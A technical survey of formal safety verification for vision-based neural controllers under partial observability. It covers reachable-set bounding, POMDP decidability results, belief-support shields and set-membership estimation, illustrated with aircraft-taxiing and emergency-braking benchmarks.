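# Partial observability and perception uncertainty in the safety verification of learned policies

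## How a neural controller acts without seeing the true state

A neural controller is a neural network, or a chain of networks and simple rules, that turns sensor readings into control actions such as a steering angle or a braking command. Engineers also call it a learned policy because they train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Research groups have built such controllers for cars, aircraft and drones, where a wrong action can kill someone. Testing finds some of the dangerous cases, while safety verification aims to prove, by computing over whole sets of situations, that the machine never enters a state its designers have declared unsafe, such as being off the runway or in contact with the car ahead.

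A safety proof needs a mathematical description of everything that can happen. A good description usually exists for the machine's motion, but not for the camera. The controller acts on an image, while the safety property concerns positions and speeds, which the image alone may not determine. Control theorists call this condition partial observability.

### The closed loop

Three equations describe the system:

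s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t))

o(t) = h(s(t), ω)

u(t) = π(o(t))

The state s(t) holds the quantities that determine what happens next and whether the system is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle and the speed. The dynamics function f gives the next state from the present state and the action u(t). Some papers add a disturbance to f, for wind or a slipping tyre. The neural controller, or policy π, receives the observation o(t) from the sensor h, which covers everything between the scene and the array of pixels. The symbol ω stands for anything that changes the image without changing the state.

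Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, write the loop in this form. They assume that f is known, but that h and how ω varies are unknown. While the machine runs, the controller receives only o(t).

Combining the equations gives s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(h(s(t), ω))). Researchers call this system a closed loop because each action affects the next state, which affects the next image and therefore the next action. An error rate measured on a fixed set of images does not establish how the machine will behave, because its mistakes influence which images it receives next.

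The notation doesn't specify whether the environment value stays fixed throughout a run, like fog that lasts a whole drive, or can change at each step, like glare that lasts a single frame. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use a separate value at every step and let each one vary freely. A proof under this reading also covers constant fog, since the value can be the same at every step. But it must also cover unrealistic sequences, such as noon turning to dusk and back within a tenth of a second, so some controllers that would be safe on any real road may fail verification.

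### Why the state is unknown

Two different states can produce the same observation. A still frame of a stopped car 20 m ahead looks the same whether the camera is approaching at 5 m/s or at 25 m/s. Since π is a function, it outputs the same action in both cases, and training cannot change that. To distinguish the two states, the controller needs more information, such as a speedometer reading or a memory of earlier frames from which it can form a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states.

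In other cases, the image contains the needed information, but the perception network estimates the state incorrectly. The difference between the estimated and true states is the perception error. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) compared a network's estimates of an aircraft's position and heading with the true values on simulated runway images. The estimates followed the true values with some noise. A larger network or better training data can reduce this error, but neither can distinguish two states that produce the same image.

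Latent variables are unmeasured quantities that affect the image or the outcome. For the runway images, the state consists of the aircraft's sideways offset and heading. The distance it has rolled along the runway is not part of the state, but it changes the image because the centreline dashes move in and out of view. Lighting and skid marks also change the image. ω can represent all of these variables.

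A pedestrian hidden behind a bus has to be modelled as a component of s that the observation does not reveal, or as a disturbance on f, because the pedestrian affects what happens next, while ω in the equations above affects only the sensor. The modeller makes this choice before any software runs, and a verifier cannot correct it. If the modeller leaves the pedestrian out, the proof is still valid for the model, but it does not cover someone stepping out from behind a bus.

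In practice, these causes overlap. Fog, for example, is a latent variable that also makes more states look alike and increases perception error. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they require different fixes and, as later sections show, different assumptions in a proof.

### Reachable sets and how a verifier bounds them

A simulation follows one starting state under one sequence of conditions. A verifier follows all of them together. Let R(0) be the set of permitted starting states and Ω the set of permitted values of ω. Then

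R(t+1) = { f(s, π(h(s, ω))) : s in R(t), ω in Ω }

is the set of states that the loop can occupy one step later. The reachable set over K steps is the union of R(0) up to R(K). If it has no point in common with the unsafe states, the system is safe for K steps.

These sets contain infinitely many states and have complicated shapes, so verification software computes a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof is complete. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the larger set may be too loose an approximation. Much of the research in this field tries to distinguish these two cases.

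The software passes the enclosure through the neural network layer by layer. A typical network alternates between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1 and a unit computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. Then z lies between −2.5 and 2.5, and the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2.5. The next layer starts from that interval, and the process repeats until the software has bounds on the action.

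Plain intervals are too loose because they don't capture how two units depend on the same inputs. Current tools therefore bound each unit's value above and below by linear functions of the input. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is (z + 2.5)/2. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that bounds of this type are exact at the weighted sums and lose precision only at the nonlinear functions, and that software can tune the slopes to tighten them. If the result is still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the input set in two, or treats separately the cases in which a given unit's input is positive and negative. The proof is complete once every piece passes, but the number of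 pieces can become very large.

Verifying the controller and the dynamics together adds another difficulty, because the verifier must track how the control input depends on the state. Suppose a one-dimensional state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller is u = −x/2, and the dynamics are x′ = x + u. The true next state is x/2, so the interval shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the controller first finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the interval for x, and concludes that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The controller halves x at every step, but it appears unstable because the calculation treats u as independent of x.

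Cai and colleagues call this the one-step error. They distinguish it from the multi-step error, which arises when the verifier divides the state space into a grid and rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after each step, so that small overshoots accumulate. To reduce the first error, they treat the dynamics as one more layer of the network. To reduce the second, they chain several passes through the loop into a single deep network before rounding. Both help, but a deeper network takes longer to analyse. The approach can also fail to produce any bound. This happened with one of their systems, whose dynamics contain the tangent of the steering angle, because the software's first rough interval for that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They had to use another method for that system.

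Akinwande and colleagues extend the chaining by representing the whole horizon as one graph, with linear bounds on the network and on the nonlinear parts of the dynamics. This lets the verifier keep the relations between early and late steps. They still call scalability the central obstacle, and they consider systems whose controllers receive the exact state.

### What verifiers achieve when the state is known

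If the controller receives the exact state, then h(s, ω) = s and ω drops out. This easier problem is the baseline for what follows. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers for it and verified them over a fixed number of steps from every starting state in a given box.

Verification covered 80 steps in lane following, where the state consists of lateral offset, angle and speed. It covered 50 steps for a planar quadrotor, a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane among five obstacles, and 15 steps for a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. The quadrotor models use a time step of 0.02 s, so those proofs cover 1 s and 0.3 s of flight. These periods are short, but the best of the five existing training methods used for comparison allowed only 8 verified steps in lane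 following and 4 for the three-dimensional quadrotor.

The lane-following controllers from the older methods stayed safe in 500-step simulations from more than 99.9% of sampled starting states, but the verifier could prove safety from all starting states over only 7 or 8 steps. The verifier's bounds loosen as it chains more steps, and if the controller wasn't designed for verification, they soon become too loose to prove safety. Wu and colleagues addressed this by building the verifier into training. They penalised the controller whenever its computed bounds touched the unsafe set, and gradually lengthened the horizon. They also allowed more than one controller, chosen according to the starting state. The planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles needed four controllers. A single controller for the three-dimensional quadrotor left about a quarter of the starting regions unverified.

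The verified dynamics are themselves small ReLU networks, with two layers of between 6 and 16 units, that approximate the equations of motion, so the proof applies to the approximation. Making the controller verifiable also sometimes reduced performance. In lane following it earned an average reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative, although in the other tasks the loss was small or zero. Even with these limits, a computer can certify every starting state in a box over dozens of steps when the state is known and the dynamics are simple.

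Replacing the state by an image undermines this in two ways. First, there are too many cells to check. Katz and colleagues divided a two-dimensional state space into 128 intervals per dimension, which makes 16,384 cells. Their controller receives a 128-pixel image, and dividing each pixel's range into 128 intervals would produce a number of cells with 270 digits. Second, and I think more seriously, nobody can write down the set of images to check, and unlimited computing power would not change that. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a network should recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. The pixels depend on the paint, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no formula lists the possibilities. Verifiers therefore restrict the images, or the perception error, to a bounded set that they can describe.

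### Two running examples

Researchers have tested most methods for image-based controllers on a few benchmark systems. Two of these systems recur in the following sections, and the appendix to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes both in full.

In aircraft taxiing, a Cessna 208B rolls down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The images come from a flight simulator. Software crops each one, converts it to greyscale and reduces it to 8 by 16 pixels. The state is the offset p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ. A network produces estimates p̂ and θ̂ from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle: φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂. With a time step of 0.05 s and 5 m between the front and back wheels, the dynamics are

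p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.25 sin θ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 tan φ(t)

The controller updates φ once a second and holds it constant between updates, so each image sets φ for 5 m of travel. A run lasts 320 steps, or 16 s. The aircraft starts up to 10 m to either side of the centreline, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees in either direction, and is unsafe when it is more than 10 m from the centreline.

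In emergency braking, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance d and the speed v. A forward camera in a driving simulator supplies a frame of 32 by 32 pixels 20 times a second, and a perception network estimates d from it. The controller, a second network that its makers trained by reinforcement learning, receives this estimate together with the true speed. That arrangement removes the ambiguity of the still frame, and leaves distance as the only quantity that the controller has to take from the image. Its output is a braking command u between 0 and 1:

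d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.05 v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u(t))

Full braking gives a deceleration of 7.93 m/s². The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even with no braking command, which makes the controller's task easier. Starting distances run from 0 to 60 m and starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and the car is unsafe once the distance d reaches zero. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 s, just long enough for a car starting at 30 m/s to stop without braking.

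The sources give different constants for the braking benchmark. Cai and colleagues, who introduced it to this line of work, print the deceleration as 0.009u + 0.0042, while Akinwande and colleagues took their values from the released model. The two sets agree if Cai and colleagues' figures are the fraction of the 30 m/s speed range that the car loses in one step: 0.009 × 30 / 0.05 is 5.40, and 0.0042 × 30 / 0.05 is 2.52.

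### The form of a safety claim

A provable safety claim must specify from which starting states, under which observations, for how many steps and with what probability the controller is safe.

From some starting states, no controller can avoid failure. An aircraft 10 m from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards is 4 cm over the edge after the first 0.05 s, whatever the steering does, because the first change in p depends only on θ. The braking system has many more such states. A car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop under full braking, and integrating the stopping distance over the whole range of speeds shows that even a controller that sees the true state would fail from a little under a third of the starting rectangle. A verifier that certifies two thirds of that rectangle may therefore have certified nearly all the states from which the car can stop in time.

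Partial observability makes it hard to define the observations that a safety claim covers. The claim may cover every image that the real camera could deliver, every image from a model of the camera, or every estimate within a stated distance of the true state. Only the first kind of claim is directly about the vehicle on the road.

A proof over 15 steps does not cover the sixteenth unless the reachable set has stopped changing. If the loop can never leave a set of safe states once it enters, the safety claim holds from then on.

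Probability can enter in several places, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Ma and colleagues draw N starting states at random, verify each of them separately for K steps against all values of ω, and count the number V that pass. Their theorem then states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state from the same source is safe for K steps is at least

V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

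Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. For δ = 0.05, the square-root term subtracts 0.03, so even if every sampled state passed, they could claim only that at least 97% of starting states are safe, with 95% confidence. The 95% accounts for the randomness of the sample. Neither figure is a probability over weather conditions, because they assign ω no probability and the proof must hold for its worst value. For the proof, Ma and colleagues also replace the real camera with a generative network and assume that every real image lies within a fixed distance ε of some image this network can produce.

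## Theorems on what hidden state makes impossible or costly

Suppose low sun saturates the wing camera of the taxiing aircraft, so that every frame is white. In state A, the aircraft is 9 m from the centreline (p = 9) and points outwards (θ = 10°). State B is the mirror image, with p = −9 and θ = −10°. In both states, the aircraft leaves the runway in a little over a second unless it turns back towards the centreline, but the turn that does this in A steers it further outwards in B.

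A deterministic policy that receives only the current frame always outputs the same steering angle for a white image. The aircraft runs off the edge from A if that angle is zero or positive, and from B if it is zero or negative, so every such policy fails from at least one of the two states.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem. If the policy turns the way A requires with probability q, it survives in A with probability at most q and in B with probability at most 1 − q, so in the worse of the two it survives at most half the time.

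Memory doesn't help either while the frames stay white. It then contains only white frames and the controller's own past commands, so any sequence of commands is equally likely in A and in B. No realistic sequence is safe in both, because two aircraft that receive the same commands keep a 20-degree difference in heading. The gap between them starts at 18 m, grows by almost 9 cm per time step and soon exceeds the 20 m between the two edges. Memory would help if an earlier observation had differed, for example if a single clear frame just before the glare had shown which side the aircraft was on.

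The controller can also gain information by acting, if it has an action that is safe in both states. The standard example is the tiger problem, in which an agent must choose which of two doors to open, and one hides a tiger. The agent may first listen as often as it likes, and each sound is more likely than not to indicate the tiger's door.

The argument applies only when states that look alike require conflicting safe actions. In emergency braking, full braking is the safest response at both 5 m/s and 25 m/s, so a controller that can't tell the speeds apart can still avoid the obstacle by braking early, though it will sometimes stop needlessly. The argument also requires mistakes to be irreversible, as a collision is. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two look-alike states call for opposite actions, but the wrong action only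 delays the agent. An agent that keeps choosing at random in those states reaches its goal with probability 1.

### How much a sensor has to reveal

Most sensors give some information about the state, but not an exact reading. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a limit on what any policy can achieve with a given sensor, regardless of network size, training method or amount of computation.

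For a single decision, let R₀ be the best expected reward without a sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let I be the mutual information between state and observation, which measures how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the state. The best expected reward with the sensor is then at most the largest p for which

p ln(p/R₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I

The left-hand side measures how far a success rate of p is from R₀, the success rate when acting without observations. If the reward is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one, the formula limits the probability of safety.

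If we treat the turn in the white-frame example as one decision, with A and B equally likely, then R₀ = 1/2 and I = 0, and the largest permitted p is 1/2, as before. Adding a sensor that indicates the correct side 90% of the time raises I to 0.368 (in natural-logarithm units), and the formula gives p ≤ 0.9. A policy that always follows the sensor reaches 0.9, so the limit is exact in this case.

Majumdar and colleagues extend the limit to several steps by working backwards from the last one. They test it on a robot in a row of five states, one of which is lava and one the goal. Over five steps, the robot earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 for each step in lava and 0.1 for each step elsewhere. When the sensor returns a random state, and so gives no information, their algorithm gives an upper limit of 3.5. The limit is nearly exact in this case, because the fixed sequence left, right, right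 reaches the goal from every permitted start and earns 3.425 on average. A robot that saw its state exactly would earn 4.1 on average, so the blind robot loses about a sixth of that reward. The loss is no larger because one plan works from every start, which shows that the limit depends on the task as well as the sensor.

The motivating question is whether a car with only cameras has a collision rate that no software could improve on. The theorem doesn't answer it yet, because computing the limit requires a finite set of actions and a formula for the probability density of each observation in each state, and no one has such a formula for a road camera. The limit can show that a sensor is inadequate for a task, but a high limit doesn't show that any particular controller is safe. A later section describes an experiment that measured mutual information on a robot.

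### Beliefs and belief supports

Most theorems about hidden state use the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a table of probabilities P(s′, o | s, u). Each entry gives the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′ and produces observation o. The table replaces the dynamics f and the sensor h in the previous section's closed loop, and it assigns a probability to every possible effect of ω and the disturbances.

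The controller's knowledge at any moment is its belief b. After action u and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) P(s′, o | s, u) / P(o | b, u)

where the denominator is the total probability of observing o and makes the new belief sum to 1. A POMDP is equivalent to a fully observable process whose states are beliefs. That process has infinitely many states, because probabilities vary continuously.

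For some questions, the controller needs only the belief support, which is the set of states that are still possible, and not their exact probabilities. For example, suppose a car has stopped near a bus, and the model has three states: nobody is behind the bus (E), a pedestrian is hidden there (H), or the car has hit the pedestrian (X). Nobody arrives or leaves. The car can creep forward to look, or drive on.

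Creeping never causes a collision. In E it yields the observation "clear" or "blocked", each with probability 1/2, and in H it yields "person" or "blocked", each with probability 1/2. Driving in E always yields "quiet". Driving in H has a probability of 1/10 of yielding "impact" and leading to X. Otherwise it yields "quiet" and the state remains H.

The car starts without knowing whether anyone is there, so the first support is {E, H}. To find what follows an action, take every state in the support, list each next state and observation that has a probability above zero, and group the next states by observation. Creeping from {E, H} leads to {E} after "clear", to {H} after "person" and back to {E, H} after "blocked". Repeating this for each new support gives the whole process:

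| Support | Action | Observation and next support |
|---|---|---|
| {E, H} | creep | clear: {E}; person: {H}; blocked: {E, H} |
| {E, H} | drive | quiet: {E, H}; impact: {X} |
| {E} | creep | clear or blocked: {E} |
| {E} | drive | quiet: {E} |
| {H} | creep | person or blocked: {H} |
| {H} | drive | quiet: {H}; impact: {X} |

Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) call this the belief-support MDP in *Revelations*. An MDP is a decision process whose state is visible. Reading the table backwards from {X} shows which actions are certainly safe. The car may drive only in {E} and must creep in the other two supports.

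This answer is the same whether the pedestrian is there with probability 0.5 or 0.000001. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains that any run that becomes unsafe does so after finitely many steps. If each of those steps has positive probability, so does the whole sequence, and the probability of staying safe is below 1. For a safety objective, "with probability 1" therefore means the same as "on every possible run", so the answer depends only on which transitions are possible.

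This makes the method insensitive to errors in the probabilities, but very sensitive to errors about what is possible. Suppose the camera reports "clear" once in a million times when a pedestrian is present. If the car started with a belief of 0.1 in H, its belief after "clear" is about 0.0000002, but the support is still {E, H}. The car is therefore never allowed to drive, however many times it looks. Certain safety is useful only if observations rule out some states completely.

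Supports also give wrong answers to some weaker questions. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger give an example in which three safe states look alike. From the first, the system moves at random either to a state it never leaves or to one from which it eventually fails, so it may stay safe forever. The support process combines the last two states into a single set, from which failure seems possible at every step, so eventual failure looks certain.

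A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, one for each non-empty set of states. With three states there are 7, and the bus example uses 4 of them. The runway grid of Katz and colleagues has 16,384 cells, so its number of possible supports has 4,933 digits. The observations usually make most of these unreachable, but in the worst case an algorithm must handle exponentially many.

### What an algorithm can decide

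The following results concern finite POMDPs in which the controller must succeed over an unlimited number of steps. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly. An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in exponential time, but no program can solve every instance in polynomial time. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, although solvers can often handle large instances.

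| Does a policy exist that... | Complexity |
|---|---|
| stays safe with at least a given probability between 0 and 1? | undecidable |
| stays safe with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| stays safe with probability above 0? | EXPTIME-complete |
| reaches a target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| reaches a target with probability 1 without using memory? | NP-complete |
| reaches a target with probability above 0? | a path search in a graph |

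Madani, Hanks and Condon published the basic undecidability result in 1999, and approximation is undecidable too. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes a version in which the controller receives no observations and must choose a sequence of actions. Even when it is known that either some sequence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε or every sequence succeeds with probability at most ε, no algorithm can always tell which is true, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2.

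Most of the other rows come from the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, which also shows that a policy that guarantees safety may need exponentially many memory states. The memoryless row comes from *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, by Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015). They encode the search for a policy as a logical formula and pass it to a standard solver, because many practical problems need little or no memory.

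The undecidability results don't apply to a fixed horizon, such as the 80 steps of lane following in the previous section. A finite POMDP then has finitely many deterministic policies, so a program could in principle try them all, but their number grows so quickly with the horizon that this is rarely practical.

*Revealing POMDPs* (2025) defines the value of an objective as the highest probability that policies can attain or approach. If a safety objective has value 1, some policy is safe with probability 1. Objectives that require reaching a target lack this guarantee. In the tiger problem, finding the safe door has value 1, because an agent can make its chance of error as small as it likes by listening for long enough. But no policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, since any finite series of sounds could be misleading.

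A counting argument shows why. Let n be the number of states and β the smallest non-zero probability in the model, and suppose that the starting state is known and no policy is certainly safe. Then every deterministic policy has a possible run that becomes unsafe within 2ⁿ steps, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ supports to pass through. That run has a probability of at least β to the power 2ⁿ. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the same bound applies. The risk of failure therefore can't be made arbitrarily small when certain safety is unattainable. However, the bound is too small to be a useful estimate of that risk. For a model with 20 states and β = 0.1, it is about 10 to the power of minus one million.

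The problem is easier when the hidden variable is one of k environments that stays fixed for the whole run, like fog that lasts a whole drive, and everything else is visible. For this case, *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* gives an algorithm for deciding whether safety can be guaranteed. Its running time grows with 2ᵏ and only with the square of the number of states. Ten kinds of weather would add a factor of about a thousand, which a computer can handle. The modeller has to justify assuming that the weather doesn't change mid-run.

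### Checking a controller that already exists

Almost all of these results are about finding a policy. A safety engineer usually has a trained controller already and wants to know whether it is safe, which can be a much easier problem.

A controller with m memory states settles every choice of action in a POMDP with n states, so the two together form a Markov chain with at most m × n states. Searching the chain's graph shows whether it can reach an unsafe state, and solving a system of linear equations gives the probability that it does. Suppose the controller in the bus example creeps while it observes "blocked", but drives on after three such observations in a row. It also drives on after observing "clear", and creeps for ever after observing "person". This controller needs at most five memory states, so the chain has at most 15 states. If a pedestrian is present with probability 0.1, the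 controller eventually hits them with probability 0.1 × (1/2)³ = 0.0125.

A policy with finite memory is easy to check, but finite memory alone doesn't make the search for a policy decidable. Badings and colleagues write that restricting policies to finite memory makes the problem decidable, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) show that quantitative questions remain undecidable under finite memory. Both can be true if the first statement refers to memory of a size fixed in advance and the second to finite memory of any size.

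A recurrent network stores its history in a vector of real numbers, so its combination with even a three-state POMDP can have infinitely many states. Carr, Jansen and Topcu addressed this in 2021 by extracting a controller with finitely many memory states from a trained recurrent network and checking the resulting Markov chain. If the check failed, they refined the extracted controller or retrained the network. The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so the machine has to run that controller unless someone proves that the network always behaves the same way.

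Continuous states and image inputs create a second difficulty. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) address part of it in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* by requiring the perception network to be a classifier with finitely many outputs, which they call percepts. A ReLU network of this kind divides the continuous state space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and every state within a region produces the same percept. Their software computes policies over these regions, and they apply it to car parking and aircraft collision avoidance.

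These policies maximise expected discounted reward, so a high score doesn't prove that they are safe. The classifier also receives the environment's state directly and always gives the same percept for the same state, so the model has no camera between the state and the network, and no ω for fog or glare. Modelling a runway centreline that looks different at noon and at dusk would require adding lighting as a state variable, with a formula for its effect on the pixels.

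### Shields that track the possible states

A shield is a program that runs alongside a learned policy and blocks unsafe actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields from belief supports. Before training, they compute the winning supports, from which some policy can satisfy the safety requirement with probability 1. At run time, a state estimator updates the support after each observation, and the shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is also winning.

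An action that is harmless in every possible state may still be blocked. Suppose a manoeuvre keeps the aircraft on the runway for now from every state in the current support, but could leave it in either A or B with a white frame. The next support would then contain both A and B, which have no safe action in common.

The shield doesn't need the model's probabilities. To avoid unsafe states, the model only has to include every transition that is possible in reality, and extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1, the set of transitions has to be exactly right, because a transition that doesn't exist in reality could make an unreachable goal seem reachable.

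Carr and colleagues tested the shields in six simulated tasks on small grids, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. Averaged over the tasks, an agent without a shield violated the safety requirement in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training. The shielded agent never violated it in either phase. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input, without blocking any actions, did not make it safe.

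They also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes to see whether the agent had learned to act safely without it. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while reducing its influence gradually led to 27 and 5. So training under a shield made the policy much safer, but the guarantee ended when the shield was switched off.

Computing the shield takes the most computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces it by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a local shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check moves out of that part. The agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow.

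In the trap maze with 257 states, a single shield took 6,314 seconds to compute and the divided version took 1,504. With 401 states, the single shield was unfinished after 100,000 seconds, while the divided version took 1,605. The number of states is a poor guide to the difficulty, since a single shield for a robot-interception task with 9,690 states took 1,861 seconds. The maze is harder because the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so many positions look the same and the number of supports grows.

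The divided shields also produced no violations. They made learning somewhat slower, with 75% of runs successful during training compared with 90% under a single shield, but both reached 95% afterwards. The reported model sizes show a smaller gain than the abstract's claim of environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can handle. In each task, the largest model with a stated size that only the divided method could solve is 1.6 to 5 times as large as the largest that a single shield could solve. The unshielded counts are again 3,153 and 1,023, but this paper evaluates four tasks and the earlier one six, so the figures may come from the earlier experiments.

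The proof for the divided shields also doesn't guarantee that a permitted action always exists. It shows only that no permitted action enters an unsafe state. If the local shields disagree, they may block every action. Standing still is a fallback for a robot on a grid but not for an aircraft in flight.

The theorem predicts zero violations when the simulator and the shield use the same model, so the experiments are mainly evidence about computing time and learning speed. On a real vehicle, the shield would be only as reliable as its list of the states that could produce each observation. The grid tasks have a handful of observations and an exact list of states for each, but neither is true of a camera. A later section describes shields that instead estimate the possible states from sampled perception errors.

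## Why the uncertainty is confined to a finite or bounded set

The belief-support methods of the previous section work only if some observations rule out some states completely. For a real sensor, the modeller has to assume this, for example that a distance estimate is never off by more than 2 m or that the weather is one of four kinds. Most proofs of permanent safety need an assumption like this, because otherwise the probability of staying safe usually falls to zero over time.

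### Finite support and bounded support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values it can produce. A distribution has finite support if it puts all its probability on finitely many values, such as clear, rain and fog. It has bounded support if it puts all its probability inside a bounded set, such as the interval from −2 m to 2 m, which contains infinitely many values. Every finite set of numbers is also bounded. The Gaussian distribution has neither finite nor bounded support, because it gives some probability to every interval, however far from the mean.

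Authors use these terms loosely. Signal processing engineers often say "finite support" to mean that a function is zero outside a finite interval, which is bounded support in the sense used here. Badings and colleagues describe disturbances as "set-bounded" and also use "support" for the list of transitions that a model allows.

With finitely many values, a verifier can check each case in turn or build tables like the one for the car behind the bus. With a bounded interval, it has to enclose all the values at once, as the reachable-set methods do. In both cases the verifier can ignore the probabilities. Badings and colleagues point out that an engineer may treat random noise with bounded support as an unknown disturbance inside that bound and require safety for every value. They add that this can be much more cautious than calculating with the probabilities.

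### Tracking every state that is still possible

Replacing probabilities with bounds is an older idea than neural controllers. In 1968, Fred Schweppe published "Recursive state estimation: Unknown but bounded errors and system inputs", whose method encloses the possible states of a linear system in an ellipsoid. Hans Witsenhausen studied the same sets of possible states that year, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes developed the approach further in 1971. Engineers now call it set-membership estimation, and *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (2015) cites Schweppe and the Bertsekas and Rhodes paper as its sources. *Exact recursive estimation of linear systems subject to bounded disturbances* (2014) uses the term "state uncertainty set" for the set of all current states consistent with the bounds and all measurements so far.

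Let S(t) be this set at time t, W the permitted disturbances and Ω the permitted values of ω. After the controller takes action u(t) and receives observation o(t+1), the update has two steps:

S⁻(t+1) = { f(s, u(t), w) : s in S(t), w in W }

S(t+1) = { s in S⁻(t+1) : o(t+1) = h(s, ω) for some ω in Ω }

The first line predicts the states the system could be in, and the second keeps only those that could have produced the new observation. If the observation is an estimate ŝ with an error of at most e, the condition in the second line becomes |ŝ − s| ≤ e. In a finite model, the same update produces the belief support.

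Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at a steady 20 m/s and measures the distance 20 times a second with an error of at most 2 m. A first reading of 40 m puts the true distance between 38 and 42 m. One step later the car is 1 m closer, so the predicted range is 37 to 41 m. A second reading of 40.5 m allows 38.5 to 42.5 m, which leaves 38.5 to 41 m. The next predicted range is 37.5 to 40 m. A third reading of 36.5 m allows 34.5 to 38.5 m, which leaves 37.5 to 38.5 m, a range of 1 m compared with 4 m after the first reading.

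An error outside the bound can remove the true state from the set. If the true distance at the third reading is 38 m and the sensor reports 40.9 m, the update leaves 38.9 to 40 m. That range excludes the true distance, but there is no sign of the mistake, so a non-empty set doesn't prove that the assumptions are true. A reading of 43 m would leave no possible distance, which would prove that at least one assumption is false.

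Rohou (2026), in *Contractor Filters*, gives a version that tolerates a set number of bad readings. It assumes that at most q readings in any window of ℓ have errors outside the bound, and it keeps the states that agree with at least ℓ − q of the readings. Suppose at most one in any three of the car's readings is bad. The three intervals, moved forward to the time of the third reading, are 36 to 40 m, 37.5 to 41.5 m and 38.9 to 42.9 m. At least two of them cover every distance from 37.5 to 41.5 m. This range contains the true distance of 38 m, but it is as wide as the range from a single reading. The assumption is weaker than requiring every error to stay within the bound, but it still requires that no window contain more than q bad readings.

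Rohou compared this filter with a particle filter, which represents the belief with many weighted sample states, on simulated localisation tasks. The set-membership filter kept the true state in every configuration he tested. The particle filter became unreliable when the errors had a persistent bias or when different places produced similar readings, because it can discard a group of samples that later turns out to contain the true state. In theory, the set-membership filter always keeps the true state when the errors respect the assumed bounds and number of outliers, so the comparison is more informative about the particle filter.

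### Why unbounded noise rules out permanent safety

Suppose that, from every safe state and whatever the controller does, the next step leaves the safe set with a probability of at least p, where p is above zero. Let P(t) be the probability of staying safe for t steps. A system that has been safe for t steps stays safe for one more with a probability of at most 1 − p, so

P(t+1) ≤ (1 − p) P(t)

and therefore P(T) ≤ (1 − p)^T. This tends to zero as T grows, however small p is. The steps don't have to be independent, because the bound of p holds after any history.

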